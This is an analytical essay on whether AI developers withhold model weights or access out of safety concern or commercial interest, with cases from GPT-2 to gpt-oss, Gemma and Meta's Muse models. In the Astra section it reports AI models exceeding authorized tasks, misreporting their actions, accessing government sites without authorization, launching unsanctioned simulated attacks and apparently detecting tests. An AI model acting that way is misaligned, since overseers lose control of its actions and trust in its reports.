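In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It published the weights of a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) but withheld those of the full version, which had 1.5 billion. OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", as quoted in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019). OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media as examples.

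In 2019, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model on November 5. Its report describes this as a staged release that began in February. But MIT Technology Review wrote in August that OpenAI had adopted the term "staged release" in May, when it revised its earlier decision to withhold the full model, so OpenAI had not at first promised to publish the full weights.

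Between stages, OpenAI looked for signs of misuse and shared the unpublished model with four research institutions. Researchers at Cornell asked people to rate the credibility of text from three versions of the model out of 10. The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. A center at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI built a detector that recognized the full model's output about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone.

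Other groups could soon build GPT-2 themselves. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated it, but nobody had yet published a full-size model. Hugging Face decided not to release a large version. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the larger versions of Grover, a similar model, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a small version of its own model. For a few months, several developers with different interests followed something like a common rule.

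OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019. Others had released larger models by then, so withholding it prevented less harm than before. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field a test case of a complete staged release. It had found no strong evidence of misuse, only some discussion of spam and phishing, though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. It also thought the full model's writing was little more convincing than that of the version already available.

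A staged release also works only if nobody leaks the model before the company plans to publish it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

OpenAI clearly withheld weights in this case, and it acted much as we would expect if safety were the reason. It held them back while it was unsure, gathered evidence, and published them when the added danger looked small. It is less clear what OpenAI gave up. It had no language model on sale, so it lost no customers. It did annoy researchers who wanted the model, and Sutskever had written in 2016 that sharing research helped OpenAI recruit. But the decision also brought OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, a lot of attention a month before it announced a for-profit company that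 could take money from investors.

OpenAI hoped its staged release of GPT-2 would be a useful test case for the developers of future powerful models, but it didn't follow that procedure with GPT-3, whose weights it never published. GPT-3 was more powerful than GPT-2, which could justify a longer wait, but it was also the first of these models that OpenAI could sell.

### The Claude that Anthropic did not launch in 2022

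In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training a chatbot far more capable than anything Amodei had seen, but he decided not to release it. According to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, the startup of roughly 50 people stood to win fame and fortune by releasing it. Amodei wanted more internal safety testing and feared setting off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023.

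Perrigo estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. When they spoke in 2024, Amodei said he suspected it was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". In a podcast interview that NDTV reported in February 2026, he called it "very commercially expensive" and said Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI because of it. He thought the world had probably gained a few months.

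These estimates were made in hindsight. In the summer of 2022 nobody had seen how many people would use a chatbot, so Anthropic may have expected to lose much less than it did. Amodei also has an interest in making the sacrifice sound large. Still, Perrigo reports that Amodei knew at the time what a launch might bring, and a small company with rich competitors had a strong commercial reason to launch first.

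The best commercial explanation is that Anthropic was investing in its reputation. Many people concerned about AI safety saw the decision to hold back as a sign that the company put safety ahead of money, and by 2024 it had raised more than $7 billion. Jack Clark, a co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was to show that safer technology makes more money. But a reputation for caution would have had to be worth more than being first with a product like ChatGPT, and it is doubtful anyone at Anthropic made that calculation in 2022.

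Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma because he thought the market rewarded companies that took risks and punished responsible ones. After OpenAI released its model, he concluded that the arms race had begun and that Anthropic could release its own. Anthropic's restraint therefore depended on what others did, as a social norm does in Bicchieri's account. However, there is no sign that OpenAI had agreed to such a norm or thought it was breaking one.

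Anthropic withheld access to Claude, and neither account mentions publishing its weights. Someone who feared that demonstrating a chatbot would start a race would presumably have been even more reluctant to give every competitor a copy of the model. But that fear can't explain why the first Claude's weights are still unpublished, because the race began in 2022.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic had concluded that the model was too good at hacking for a broad release to be responsible. Instead, it gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools.

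Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it pays only for the computing they use. The restriction was also fairly short. On June 9 Anthropic launched Mythos 5, which was modestly stronger, and Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards for general use.

Glasswing can easily be read as a commercial move. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported in May that major companies and governments were clamoring for access to models like Mythos. Glasswing gave large organizations access to a product they might later pay for, and serving a few partners takes less computing power than serving the public. The program may well have brought in more business than it cost. But a company that wanted only to sell the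 model could have offered partners early access without making everyone else wait two months.

### OpenAI's Astra models

OpenAI held back two of its models in quick succession. On August 7, 2026, it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). "Critical" is the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused certain training for two weeks after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and held back some larger training runs for longer. The company decided that Astra met the critical threshold, strengthened the safeguards, and launched the model on September 3.

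The delay lasted only a few weeks but came at an awkward time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic insisted it didn't need to slow down because its own safety measures were good enough.

At the end of September OpenAI scrapped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was expected to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). But *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within its authorized tasks and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (*OpenAI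 delays latest model over security concerns*, Japan Today).

OpenAI announced that it was scrapping Astra 6.1 the day before its annual developer conference. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, Jackson notes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026). OpenAI later described a pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

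OpenAI could recover some of that cost. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls a cost "reducible" if a company pays it up front but can offset it over time. OpenAI planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so most of what it had spent on training was not wasted. Until it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old when OpenAI shelved its successor.

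A company also has a business reason not to sell an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science, compared OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout to a carmaker's refusal to sell a vehicle whose brakes sometimes fail. He meant that OpenAI was right, but a carmaker would also worry about lawsuits and lost customers. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorization, and Brockman was due at a White House event on AI the next day.

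OpenAI left GPT-6 Astra on sale. On the day the news about GPT-6.1 broke, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson adds that the model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so the result may not apply to ordinary use. Withdrawing a flagship with paying customers would have been a much greater sacrifice than postponing its replacement.

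### GPT-5.6 and Google's Flamingo

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because the Trump administration asked it in June 2026 to limit the model at first to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Altman told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model". In a blog post quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI complained that this kind of process kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It released GPT-5.6 broadly on July 9, about two weeks after the request became public.

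The delay cost OpenAI some sales, but it reveals little about the company's sense of responsibility, because OpenAI objected to the process while complying with it. The episode also makes the Astra cases harder to interpret. By August OpenAI knew that officials were prepared to intervene and had seen Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the Commerce Department's order in June. A company in that position might slow down voluntarily to keep control of its own timetable.

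The nearest Google case is Flamingo, a DeepMind model for images and text that Bengio and colleagues place at the fully closed end of their scale of access. But Flamingo was a research system, and we can't tell what Google would have earned from it just because Google kept it closed. Caution, competition or a lack of interest in turning it into a product could each explain that decision. DeepMind did discuss the importance of publication norms after OpenAI withheld GPT-2, but doing so didn't require it to give anything up.

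### Whether warnings of danger are advertising

Skeptics have long suspected that companies call their models dangerous to make them sound impressive. MIT Technology Review reported that some AI researchers dismissed the GPT-2 decision as a publicity stunt, while others thought it a smart precaution. Mythos Preview drew the same suspicion. According to a news story carried by TPI Media Group in April 2026, awe at Anthropic's technology helps its business and would make it more attractive to investors if it sold shares. Anthropic has built a safety narrative that strengthens its market position, according to an analysis from Fudan University.

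One way to examine the charge is to ask whether the danger was real. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research institute Epoch AI, separates finding a software flaw from exploiting it, since an attacker has to do both.

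To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal, partly because they were looking at results from an earlier version of Mythos Preview.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked. One startup claimed that even small open-weight models could recognize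 several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

Epoch concluded that Mythos' cyber capabilities were more than hype and that releasing them widely would probably force people to patch software much faster. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin was less sure, telling critics who thought his coverage alarmist that he was "50/50" on the question.

Anthropic thus had a real danger to warn about, at least from exploitation, but a true warning can still be good advertising. The accuracy of a warning doesn't show why a company gave it, since executives can exaggerate a danger they sincerely fear and marketers can describe a real one accurately because it helps sales.

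Frightening people about a product can hurt a company in ways that ordinary advertising doesn't, which counts against the skeptics' view that the warnings are marketing. According to Axios' source, the administration intervened over GPT-5.6 because it had "Mythos-like" capability, so a reputation for danger can bring restrictions on both the company that earned it and its competitors. Jackson adds that investors have responded badly to talk of unsafe models, and that many people working on AI plainly believe the dangers are real. OpenAI eventually released the full GPT-2 model and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse, which would be odd if the company had been trying to make the model sound fearsome.

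Publicity may still have been one motive among several. That motive fits Mythos Preview best, because Anthropic was selling a closely related model within two months. It fits the Claude of 2022 worst, because Anthropic kept that model quiet when it could have got far more publicity by launching it.

### Which cases involved weights

| Case | What the company held back | For how long | What it gave up |
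|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Weights of the larger versions | Up to nine months | Some goodwill among researchers, but no sales |
| Claude, 2022 | All public access | From summer 2022 to March 2023 | Probably the lead in consumer AI |
| Mythos Preview | General access | About two months, until a similar model was on sale | General sales and up to $100 million in credits |
| GPT-6 Astra | Access and some training | Several weeks | Earlier sales |
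| GPT-6.1 Astra | All public access | Permanently, though a successor followed in November | An upgrade, and perhaps some customers |
| GPT-5.6 | General access, at the government's request | About two weeks | Earlier sales |

Of these cases, only GPT-2 and gpt-oss involved a proposal to publish weights. GPT-2 is at best a weak example of a company losing something by holding back, since OpenAI may have gained more from the attention than it lost in goodwill. OpenAI postponed gpt-oss more than once in 2025, and Samaa TV reported Altman as saying that weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out.

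These cases are still evidence about motives. If Amodei gave up a likely fortune in 2022 partly because he feared a race, then concern about safety could change what Anthropic did, and it would be strange if it had no influence on a decision as permanent as publishing weights. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra, though less strongly, because companies also have ordinary reasons not to ship a faulty product. A company willing to lose all the income from a model for a while would presumably accept the smaller loss, if any, from selling access and keeping the weights.

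That inference covers new and possibly dangerous models, but not old ones, whose dangers the companies have had years to study. It also can't show that safety is why the companies withhold the weights of models they consider safe enough to sell. In each of the access cases, the company later sold that model or a successor without publishing the weights, as it would have done if it had cared only about revenue.

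## How OpenAI and Google changed course when open rivals caught up

At the start of 2025, OpenAI had not published the weights of a new language model for more than five years. Then the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model that did much of what OpenAI was charging for, and less than seven months later OpenAI published one too. Either a shared norm or commercial interest could explain this change, because when a strong open rival already exists, publishing sacrifices less revenue and adds less danger. The order of events and the reasons people gave along the way are better evidence of the motive than the reversal itself.

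### From R1 to gpt-oss

In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Goldman, it shook the industry because it did this at a much lower cost. Altman soon conceded that DeepSeek had narrowed OpenAI's lead. Around the same time, he made his remark about the wrong side of history. According to Willison's record of it, he added that OpenAI needed a different open-source strategy, though this was "not our current highest priority". He mentioned no new evidence about the dangers of open models. His language was moral, but it implied a norm of sharing, which OpenAI had failed to keep.

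On March 31, Altman announced that OpenAI would release an open-weight reasoning model within months, after asking developers what would make it useful (Reuters, *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months*). Goldman (2025) points out in *Why OpenAI caved to open-source* that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation, so the company wasn't short of money.

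Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, attributed the change to startups and developers who wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI could not easily serve these customers through an API. If a bank won't send its records to outside servers, OpenAI loses no API sales by giving it a model to download, and may win other business from it. Analysts gave Goldman similar reasons. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks said an open model would give OpenAI a presence where customers didn't want ChatGPT or the API, and that without one it would lose influence and goodwill. He expected the model to be big, but not so big that it competed with OpenAI's paid products.

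Safety came up in March mainly as a reason to keep other models closed. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the United States needed a balance of open models to spread its technology and closed ones to "protect America's strategic advantage and prevent misuse". Rao thought OpenAI was "talking out of both sides". That seems a little harsh, because a company can consistently publish some models and withhold others, but Lehane did not say how OpenAI would decide which to publish.

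OpenAI then missed two dates. In June, Altman said the model would come later in the summer because the research team had made "unexpected and quite amazing" progress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer*. In July, about a week before the new launch date, he postponed it again and gave no new date. heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* attributes this second delay to security concerns. Aidan Clark, who led research on the model, called it phenomenal but said the standard for an open release was high because "This one can't be deprecated" (The Decoder), meaning that OpenAI could not retire it as it retires a product. The July delay is the first time in this sequence that caution visibly changed what OpenAI did, and it delayed the release by about three weeks.

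### What OpenAI released and what it kept

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two gpt-oss models. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor, while the smaller has 21 billion and needs only 16 gigabytes of memory. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model did better on standard tests than o3-mini, a closed reasoning model, and came close to the newer o4-mini. OpenAI was giving away a model nearly as good as one it sold, but two days later it gave customers a better reason to pay by releasing GPT-5.

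OpenAI did not release the training data, the training methods or the weights of any model in its paid products. Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, told followers before the launch that OpenAI had used only publicly known design elements so that rivals would learn nothing about its best models. The model card is consistent with this, since it describes a standard design in which a simple router sends each piece of text to 4 of 128 specialized subnetworks. OpenAI also chose the Apache 2.0 license, which, unlike xAI's license for Grok 2, lets people use the model to train others, so it apparently thought competitors had little to gain from doing so.

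The model was cheap to make by OpenAI's standards. Training the larger version took 2.1 million GPU-hours, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour, though Altman said the model drew on billions of dollars of earlier research. Greg Brockman described open models as "complementary to the other products that we release". This is a commercial rationale, since a free product can help sell a paid one.

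OpenAI compared gpt-oss with Chinese models on dangerous abilities but declined to do so on general ability, where it measured gpt-oss only against its own models and told reporters that others could make up their own minds. A close result on dangerous abilities was reassuring because it meant that OpenAI was adding little to the danger, but a close result on general ability would have been awkward because it would have shown customers that they had good alternatives.

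### Training a model to be dangerous

OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, sets a threshold called High. A model reaches High in biology if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats, beyond what they could manage without it. OpenAI found that the ordinary version of gpt-oss was below High in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and the ability to improve AI systems. This result alone meant little, because people can retrain a published model.

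In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars of computing who couldn't build such a model from scratch. First they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it further in each field, using OpenAI's own methods. They did not release the resulting models.

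In biology, the altered model scored lower than o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on three of four internal tests and one point higher on the fourth. OpenAI had already judged o3 below High. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than an updated R1. The altered model answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at working out why a laboratory procedure had failed. In cybersecurity, the extra training barely helped. The altered model scored below o3, and neither could complete a simulated attack on a network without hints.

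OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High even after this training. Outside scrutiny matters here because the company was judging its own model with a launch already announced. OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker with better data or tools might get more capability out of the model.

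The test is still good evidence that safety influenced the release. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused harmful requests. OpenAI could have done the same. But OpenAI had already announced the model in March, for reasons to do with customers and influence, and nothing suggests that safety prompted the release, although OpenAI used the worst-case results to decide whether to go ahead.

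### How a rival's release makes the next one easier

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance the dangerous biological abilities of open models. It first compared the altered gpt-oss mainly with the updated R1, and SecureBio found that gpt-oss generally did better. Partway through the work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI released Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to the comparison and concluded that they had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly advance those abilities. It hadn't retrained the rivals' models to be dangerous, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

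Gpt-oss thus became easier to justify while OpenAI was testing it, because two Chinese companies had published models of their own. It was reasonable for OpenAI to consider marginal risk, but a company that judges each release this way can end up publishing models it would once have withheld, without changing its principles.

In a hypothetical example, a company publishes a model only if its score for dangerous ability is at most 3 points above the best open model's score.

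| What happens | Best open model before | Score of the new model | Points added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A finishes a model | 50 | 56 | 6 | A withholds it |
| A rival without the rule finishes one | 50 | 54 | 4 | The rival publishes |
| Company A reconsiders its model | 54 | 56 | 2 | A publishes |
| Company B, with the same rule, finishes one | 56 | 59 | 3 | B publishes |
| Company A finishes a stronger model | 59 | 62 | 3 | A publishes |

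Company A eventually published a 62 under the same rule that had stopped it from publishing a 56. Only one company ignored the rule, and it did so once. The cautious companies caused the rest of the increase by treating each other's releases as part of the background.

A fixed limit would prevent this. If neither company would publish anything above 60, Company A would have to withhold its last model whatever others had done. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute as well as added danger for this reason, and the High threshold was meant to provide the fixed limit. But it isn't entirely fixed, because it depends on what novices could do with a model that they couldn't have done otherwise, and that depends partly on what they can already download. In practice, OpenAI judged gpt-oss largely by test scores and the performance of human experts, which don't change when a rival publishes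 a model.

Motives are hard to infer from the timing, because a company that applies a relative safety standard will release weights just after its rivals do, and so will one that is protecting its sales. Executives could sincerely say they had held the same view throughout.

### Gemma's growth

Unlike OpenAI, Google did not suddenly reverse course. It released the first Gemma models in February 2024, nearly a year before DeepSeek released R1, so R1 can't have prompted Google's policy of releasing open models. Google later changed how much it released and on what terms.

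Google released Gemma 4 in four sizes on April 2, 2026 (The Next Web, *Google launches Gemma 4*, 2026). The two smallest models run on phones and use about 2 billion and 4 billion parameters at a time. The third has 26 billion parameters but is fast because it activates only 3.8 billion for each token. The largest uses all of its 31 billion parameters, and Google reported that it ranked third among open models on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences. In June, Google added a 12-billion-parameter version for laptops, which Lacombe and Martins (2026), in *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*, presented as a way to work with text, images and sound on one's own machine.

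Google released earlier versions of Gemma under its own, more restrictive license, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. Google said it switched to Apache 2.0 because developers had asked for it. OpenAI had used that license for gpt-oss eight months earlier, and a developer choosing between two free models has an obvious reason to prefer the one with fewer conditions. The switch probably made little difference to safety, because a license is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack. Google seems to have made the change because it faced competition from other open models, rather than because it had changed its view of their dangers.

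Google built Gemma 4 from the same research as Gemini 3 but did not publish their scores side by side. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a rough idea of the gap. On September 1, 2026, the best open model of any size was three points behind the leading closed model on an index of general ability, and the best open model that could run on a single GPU was 23 points behind. The largest Gemma 4 and the larger gpt-oss each fit on one GPU, so both were presumably at least 23 points behind the leading closed model. The gap between Gemma and Gemini may have been smaller, since Gemini wasn't necessarily the leader.

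Chinese companies had already published models much stronger than Gemma 4 and gpt-oss, so Google and OpenAI could have done the same if they had applied only the relative standard of adding little to the danger from existing open models. Either they also have a fixed limit, or they have another reason to stay well behind. Google's announcement suggests a commercial reason. Google praised the freedom to run Gemma anywhere, but recommended Google Cloud and its own chips for large-scale use. It also promised that software written for Gemma 4 on Android phones would work with a coming version of Gemini. Google can sell several products to people who start with Gemma, but fewer of those people would need Gemini if Gemma were just as good.

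In 2024, Google promised to hold Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models. Its 2026 announcement of Gemma 4 contains no clear equivalent. Google says there that Gemma 4 went through "the same rigorous infrastructure security protocols" as its proprietary models, but that statement covers security procedures, not how dangerous an open model may be, so it doesn't show that Google lowered its standard.

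### After gpt-oss

Google has kept publishing model weights. It counted 400 million downloads of Gemma when it launched Gemma 4, and the total more than doubled in under five months. CellGemma, which Razzaq described in December 2026, is a specialized version of Gemma 4.

OpenAI has done less. In October 2025 it released gpt-oss-safeguard, a version of gpt-oss that sorts messages by a safety policy the user supplies (OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025)). In 2026 it published a small model that finds and removes personal information from text, according to LLM Reference's *OpenAI Privacy Filter Models by OpenAI* (2026). Both tools are useful but narrow, and neither competes with ChatGPT. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* still used gpt-oss-120b as a test case for the company's new chip. The models OpenAI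 announced that autumn, such as GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, were commercial products, and it appears to have published no stronger general-purpose open model since gpt-oss.

Mozilla cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models were on average about four months behind closed ones. That was just before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the gap may have widened since. In July 2026 Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights within days (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, responded that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". The phrase is more about who owns and profits from AI than about weapons, though it was one official's post and not company policy.

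A fixed safety limit could explain why OpenAI has not kept up with open rivals. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT agent, a closed model that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. A general-purpose successor to gpt-oss that was good enough to attract attention in late 2026 might well reach that level too. Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. But a model that good would also compete with OpenAI's cheaper products, so commercial interest could explain the pause equally well.

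### Anthropic under the same pressure

Anthropic also faced competition from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, but it released no model weights. DeepSeek's R1 reduced the added danger of releasing a modest model by the same amount for all three companies. If that added danger had been the deciding factor, Anthropic could have released a small Claude in 2025. It did not, which suggests either that it has a stricter rule or that it had less to gain.

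The second possibility is hard to dismiss. Google can recover some of the cost of Gemma through its cloud service, chips and phones. OpenAI has a mass-market brand to maintain, and its name exposes it to accusations of hypocrisy, which Musk made in court in 2025. Anthropic has none of these incentives, so releasing a small open Claude model would probably have brought it little beyond goodwill.

The comparison still has some value, however. Anthropic could presumably also serve the customers Lightcap described, who want to run a model on their own premises, but it has left them to others. All three companies also had reason to worry about imitation. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation. OpenAI evidently decided that it could publish an older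 level of ability without making that problem much worse. Anthropic either disagreed or had another objection. Because it has not explained why it publishes no weaker models, and its business is different, its abstention is not strong evidence of conviction.

### Two readings of the record

OpenAI and Google acted roughly as they would have if they sincerely followed a rule against publishing dangerous models. OpenAI published gpt-oss only after trying to turn it into a weapon and finding that it remained below the High threshold. It delayed the launch, let outsiders criticize the method and warned that later models might not pass. It has kept its flagships closed, and in September 2026 it concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. A year earlier, gpt-oss could not finish a simulated attack unaided. Google published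 models far less capable than the frontier and withheld Gemini.

The same record also fits companies that release weights only when doing so does little harm to their business. OpenAI changed course after a rival had damaged its lead, and its executives attributed the change to customer demand. Instead of releasing the weights of a model it sold, it built a separate one from familiar components and released it just before a better model went on sale. Google published models too small to threaten Gemini's market and used them to advertise its cloud. On this reading, the safety tests were real but rarely blocked a release, because the companies did not want to publish the models that would have failed.

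The models that OpenAI left closed in August 2025 help distinguish a shared safety norm from commercial interest. Gpt-oss was better than o3-mini and nearly as good as o4-mini, so publishing either of those too would have added very little danger. A safety rule would have allowed OpenAI to publish them, but it did not. Nor did it publish anything as capable as GPT-3 in the years after open rivals passed that level, although Altman had proposed doing so in 2022 to discourage competitors. A rule against publishing dangerous models doesn't oblige anyone to publish safe ones, so it explains only the upper limit on what OpenAI releases. Something else has to explain why the company releases so little below that limit.

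The reverse case would be a model that remains above the danger threshold after rivals have made it commercially worthless. A company following a fixed rule would keep the weights closed, while one that cared only about cost might release them. ChatGPT agent may be approaching that position, because OpenAI rated it High in July 2025 and has since launched much stronger models. OpenAI has kept its weights closed, as the rule would require, but it has also withheld those of o3-mini and GPT-4, which the rule would allow it to publish.

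## Developers with other business models: Meta, Chinese companies and Google's protein models

OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models are both their most profitable and their most dangerous, so it is useful to compare them with companies that earn money in other ways. If developers withhold weights because of danger, these companies should stop publishing them at about the same level of ability as OpenAI. If the reason is commercial, they should continue longer, like the chip and cloud company in the earlier payoff example, and stop once they want to sell access themselves.

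### Meta

Meta earns most of its money from advertising. In 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that for this reason releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" the way it would for closed providers, according to Fortune (2025). He was attributing Meta's openness to business interest and implying that his rivals stayed closed for the same reason. Zuckerberg knew Meta's motives firsthand but had no special knowledge of his rivals'.

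Mark Zuckerberg was more cautious about open source in Meta's July 30, 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The letter did not mention his earlier argument about revenue.

Zuckerberg did cite a change in ability in the letter, writing that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. He was mostly writing about future systems, though, much as OpenAI did in its Charter. Meta had no closed flagship model to sell at that point, but it was spending heavily on a new laboratory, so it had more to lose by giving its models away.

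Meta's releases in 2026 went in both directions.

| Date | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 8 | Muse Spark | Withheld them, but planned to publish a version later |
| August 10 | Muse Glimmer, a small model distilled from Muse Spark | Published them |
| September 2 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Had not decided at launch |
| Mid-October | Muse Wonder, its new flagship | Withheld them |
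| October 15 | Muse Spark Open, based on version 1.2 | Published them, with limits on commercial use |

Meta had a documented safety reason for keeping the first Muse Spark closed. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, concludes that the model without safeguards was "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta could not rule out that it would contribute materially to an attack. Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect persistent misuse, and monitored users' behavior over time. With these safeguards, it judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower". Most of them depend on Meta running the model, so the lower rating would not have applied to a downloaded copy.

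The same report contains evidence that publishing the weights would have added less danger than this suggests. Meta tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-source models on the hardest steps in making such weapons. Muse Spark scored 66.7 on chemical threats, against 53.3 for the best open model. The open model scored higher on biological threats, by 56.3 to 50.0, and both scored 92.0 on carrying out an operation. Judged by marginal risk, Meta had a reasonable case for withholding the weights over chemical weapons but a poor one over biological weapons.

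Meta's commercial plans were changing at the same time. Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang* quotes an Axios report that Muse Spark had a "shopping mode" that drew on data about users' interests. By August Meta offered access through an API as well as its own apps. In September Zuckerberg said people would use Muse free for "a huge number of tokens" and Meta would eventually take a small fee from transactions (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Muse's mission*). Meta now hoped to earn money from the model directly, so the 2024 argument fitted its business less well.

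Meta turned back toward openness in August, which these plans alone don't explain. Zuckerberg published an essay arguing that a handful of companies shouldn't control powerful AI, and that American open models had to compete with those of DeepSeek and Moonshot. Nolan (2026) suggested in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Meta also wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In July, Meta had signed the open letter against restricting open weights, even though its own best model was closed.

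Zuckerberg also made a moral case in his essay. He called a "balance of power" the foundation of safety, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, which pointed out that the essay never mentions advertising. On this view, concentrated power is dangerous, and a responsible developer publishes its models. Zuckerberg may believe this, but Meta did not publish Muse Wonder, and The Daily Upside noted that openness may also make more business sense for Meta than for its rivals.

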